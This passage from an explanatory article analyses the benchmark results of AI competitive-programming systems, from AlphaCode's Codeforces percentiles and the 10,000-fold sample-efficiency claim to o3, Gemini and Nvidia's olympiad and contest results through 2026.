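The original AlphaCode has a higher percentile among users than o1-preview, even though its rating of 1238 is 20 points lower. The user population changed between the two estimates. On *CodeElo*'s scale for November 2024, 1238 would be only around the 61st percentile, close to OpenAI's figure for o1-preview. Even scales from about the same time can differ. *CodeElo* puts 1650 at about the 92nd percentile, while OpenAI puts o1's higher rating at the 89th.

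Ratings are the better basis for comparison, but they also depend on the test. OpenAI used division 1 contests. To reduce its models' speed advantage, it gave them the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts.

OpenAI cited AlphaCode 2's 85th percentile and called o1's result a new milestone. But AlphaCode 2's 85th percentile is relative to contest entrants and o1's 89th is relative to active users, so the difference can't measure the progress between the two systems. Their estimated ratings are 23 to 43 points apart, well within the uncertainty of Horace He's estimate. On this evidence, o1 was about as strong in these contests as AlphaCode 2 had been a year earlier.

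## What does the 10,000-fold gain in sample efficiency mean?

AlphaCode 2 solved 25% of problems with about 100 samples per problem, matching the rate the original AlphaCode reached with a million. Google DeepMind therefore describes the new system as more than 10,000 times as sample efficient. The comparison uses the same 77 Codeforces problems as the main test and applies only at that solve rate.

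The 10,000-fold gain and the rise in solve rate from 25% to 43% describe the same improvement. The ratio sounds far more dramatic because extra samples raise the solve rate so slowly.

### Log-linear scaling

AlphaCode 2's solve rate rose roughly log-linearly, which means that each tenfold increase in samples added about the same number of percentage points. It went from 25% at 100 samples to 43% at a million, or 18 points over four tenfold increases. That is 4.5 points each, so for k samples per problem

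solve rate (%) ≈ 25 + 4.5 × log₁₀(k / 100).

On this line, doubling the number of samples adds about 1.4 points, or roughly one more problem out of 77. Raising AlphaCode 2's score from 43% to 61% would require four more tenfold increases, to 10 billion samples per problem.

A simple model explains the shape. Suppose each sample for a problem has probability p of being correct. The chance that k samples include at least one correct program is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is small while k is far below 1/p and close to 1 once k is several times 1/p. A correct program therefore becomes likely at around a thousand samples for a problem with p = 1/1,000, and at around a hundred thousand for one with p = 1/100,000. If the values of p are spread evenly across powers of ten, each tenfold increase in samples adds the same number of new problems.

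Contest problems do differ this widely. OpenAI later drew 1,162 samples per problem from its model o3. In one contest, 1,161 were correct for the easiest problem, 25 for the fourth and 6 for the fifth.

The line probably wouldn't hold as far as 10 billion samples. Li and colleagues measured the original AlphaCode's solve rate at different numbers of samples, with at most ten submissions, on the problems they used for tuning:

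| AlphaCode model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 41 billion parameters | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

With clustering, increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 100,000 added 5.6 points, but increasing it to a million added only 2.4 more. Larger sets of samples contain more correct programs, but also more wrong ones that pass the public tests, and the system can still submit only ten.

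### How a better model saves so many samples

Without clustering, the two models had the same solve rate at a thousand samples. After that, each tenfold increase in samples added about 5.0 percentage points for the larger model and 4.4 for the smaller one. Li and colleagues also found, across their model sizes, that better models had steeper curves. A small lead in solve rate can correspond to a large difference in the number of samples needed. The larger model was 1.7 points ahead at a million samples, but by interpolation it needed only about 340,000 to match the smaller model's result at a million.

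The 10,000-fold figure is so large partly because extra samples help AlphaCode 2 so little. At a million samples, AlphaCode 2 led the original by 18 points. It gained 4.5 points with each tenfold increase in samples, so that lead equals four tenfold increases, or a factor of 10,000. If it had gained 9 points each time, the same lead would have equaled a factor of only 100.

It is unclear whether AlphaCode 2's curve was also steeper than the original's, because Google DeepMind plotted only one result for the original on these problems, at a million samples. A model that starts from a higher solve rate also needs fewer samples to match the original, even if its curve is no steeper.

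The slow rise also makes the ratio imprecise. If the original AlphaCode had solved one more of the 77 problems, AlphaCode 2 would have needed about 200 samples to match it, and the ratio would have been about 5,000.

The ratio also depends on the solve rate at which the two systems are compared. Suppose the original AlphaCode's solve rate would have been 2.4 percentage points lower with 100,000 samples than with a million, as it was on the tuning problems. AlphaCode 2 would have needed about 30 samples to match that lower rate, so the ratio would be a little over 3,000. Nobody can calculate a ratio at AlphaCode 2's 43% solve rate, because nobody knows how many samples the original would need to reach that rate, or whether it could.

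### Better samples or better selection?

About 5% of AlphaCode 2's samples passed the public tests, so 100 samples would leave about five programs on average. The system could submit all five, so the clustering and the scoring model would make little difference. This suggests that better policy models explain most of the gain at 100 samples.

That is an inference, since Google DeepMind published no test of it. The average of five could also mislead, because an easy problem might leave 80 programs out of 100 and a hard one none. About seven in a thousand samples from the original AlphaCode's largest model passed the public tests, so the same reasoning would predict that clustering made no difference at a thousand samples. Clustering added only 0.8 points on the later test problems, but it added 4.1 on the tuning problems.

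The average pass rate doesn't explain the 10,000-fold saving either. It rose only about sevenfold from the original AlphaCode's largest model to AlphaCode 2, and the two were tested on different problems. Easy problems dominate that average, but the number of samples a system needs for a 25% solve rate depends on the hardest problems it must solve to reach that rate. On those problems, the original may have written hundreds of thousands of programs for each correct one.

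### Programs and computing cost

Sample efficiency measures how many programs are needed, not how much computation or money each one takes. Google DeepMind didn't disclose those amounts or the size of Gemini Pro. If each AlphaCode 2 sample took 100 times as much computation as one from the original, AlphaCode 2 would have reached the original's 25% solve rate with one-hundredth of the computation. There would be no saving only if each sample took 10,000 times as much, which is hard to believe. AlphaCode 2 almost certainly needed less computation to reach that rate, but outsiders can't say how much less.

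The time it takes to draw a sample can change a great deal while sample efficiency stays the same. Li and colleagues designed their 1-billion-parameter model to use less memory while sampling, and it drew 4.74 samples per second on one chip, compared with 0.37 for a version with the standard design. With 10,000 samples per problem, the two solved 17.3% and 17.0% of problems, so they were almost equally sample efficient even though the first was 13 times as fast.

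The 43% result still took a million samples per problem, or 77 million for the whole test, and the team called the system too costly to run at scale. The original AlphaCode gives some idea of the computation involved. In its simulated contests, 7,500 chips running for two hours came to 15,000 chip-hours per contest. Li and colleagues estimated that sampling took hundreds of petaFLOPS-days in total, and that training took an amount in the same range. One petaFLOPS-day is a million billion operations per second, sustained for a day.

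### From a million samples to a thousand

OpenAI built its o1-ioi system for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It combined a version of o1, trained further on programming, with a search much like AlphaCode 2's. Each IOI problem is divided into subtasks worth separate points. For each subtask, o1-ioi drew 10,000 samples, clustered them, and ranked them with the help of a learned scorer.

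In simulated Codeforces contests, the model reached a rating of 1807 without this selection. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. Filtering on the public tests accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained.

At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 with a limit of 50 submissions per problem. Choosing 50 of its samples at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. Its samples were good enough for gold, but o1-ioi, like the original AlphaCode, could not reliably pick out the right ones.

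OpenAI's later model o3 reached a rating of 2724 without a hand-built pipeline of this kind. It learned its own ways of checking programs during reinforcement learning. For some problems, it writes a slow, simple solution and a fast one, then compares their outputs. OpenAI also tested o3 on the 2024 olympiad problems after the event, drawing about a thousand samples per problem and submitting the 50 that had used the most computation. It scored 395.64, enough for gold.

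Sampling and selection still contributed to the 2724. OpenAI drew 1,162 samples per problem, and a learned scoring function chose up to ten to submit. On average, a single sample solved about 45% of the 102 problems. Ten samples picked at random would have solved about 61%, and the ten that the scoring function ranked highest solved 72%.

So o3 solved about 45% of its problems with one sample per problem, while AlphaCode 2 needed a million per problem to solve 43%, and o3's problems came from harder contests. But an o3 sample includes a long chain of reasoning, during which the model can run its program and revise it, whereas an AlphaCode 2 sample was just a program.

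### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Later systems did more testing and revision. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems. That would have placed it second among 139 university teams, according to Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, tested it, and improved it using what all of them had tried. An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

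In July 2026, another OpenAI system beat all 12 human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Two of those problems went unsolved by the human finalists. A year earlier, OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter that division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

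An Nvidia system then outscored every human on the 2026 informatics olympiad problems, with 535.4 points out of 600. The winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (also reported in Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). Nvidia ran its system during the contest under the same time and submission limits, but unofficially and without the organisers' supervision.

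*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes the system's five rounds. In each of the first four, the system wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from each other, and received their scores on each subtask. It added those scores and three of the earlier programs to the prompt for the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs and ran them on generated inputs to choose the final ten.

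AlphaCode 2 had no such feedback loop. How much the loop helps depends on how informative the feedback is. On the 2025 olympiad problems, five rounds raised the average score of a general version of the system from 344 to 502. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where a submission simply passes or fails, the average rose from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped rising.

The Nvidia system wrote at most 1,800 programs per problem in total, less than a five-hundredth of AlphaCode's million, but by a rough count it reduced the number of tokens by a factor of at most about five. Its answers, including the reasoning, averaged about 84,000 tokens on the 2025 olympiad problems, so 1,800 of them would come to about 150 million tokens. The original AlphaCode's samples had at most 768 tokens each, or 768 million for a million samples.

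Nvidia even gave up some sample efficiency so that it could generate more samples. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision and choosing other settings for speed made it generate text 3.7 times as fast, but reduced its single-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. Nvidia also used up to 760 of its GB300 chips, and Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the model and the human contestants did not have equal resources.

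By November 2026, one attempt could be enough even for a very hard problem. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese site NetEase, describes an informal test on a new Codeforces division 1 problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved. Given one prompt each and no internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5. Both programs matched a brute-force solution on every small case and agreed with each other on six large ones. The testers did not submit the programs to the Codeforces judge. Each model also had only this problem to solve, while the contestants had two hours for seven problems.
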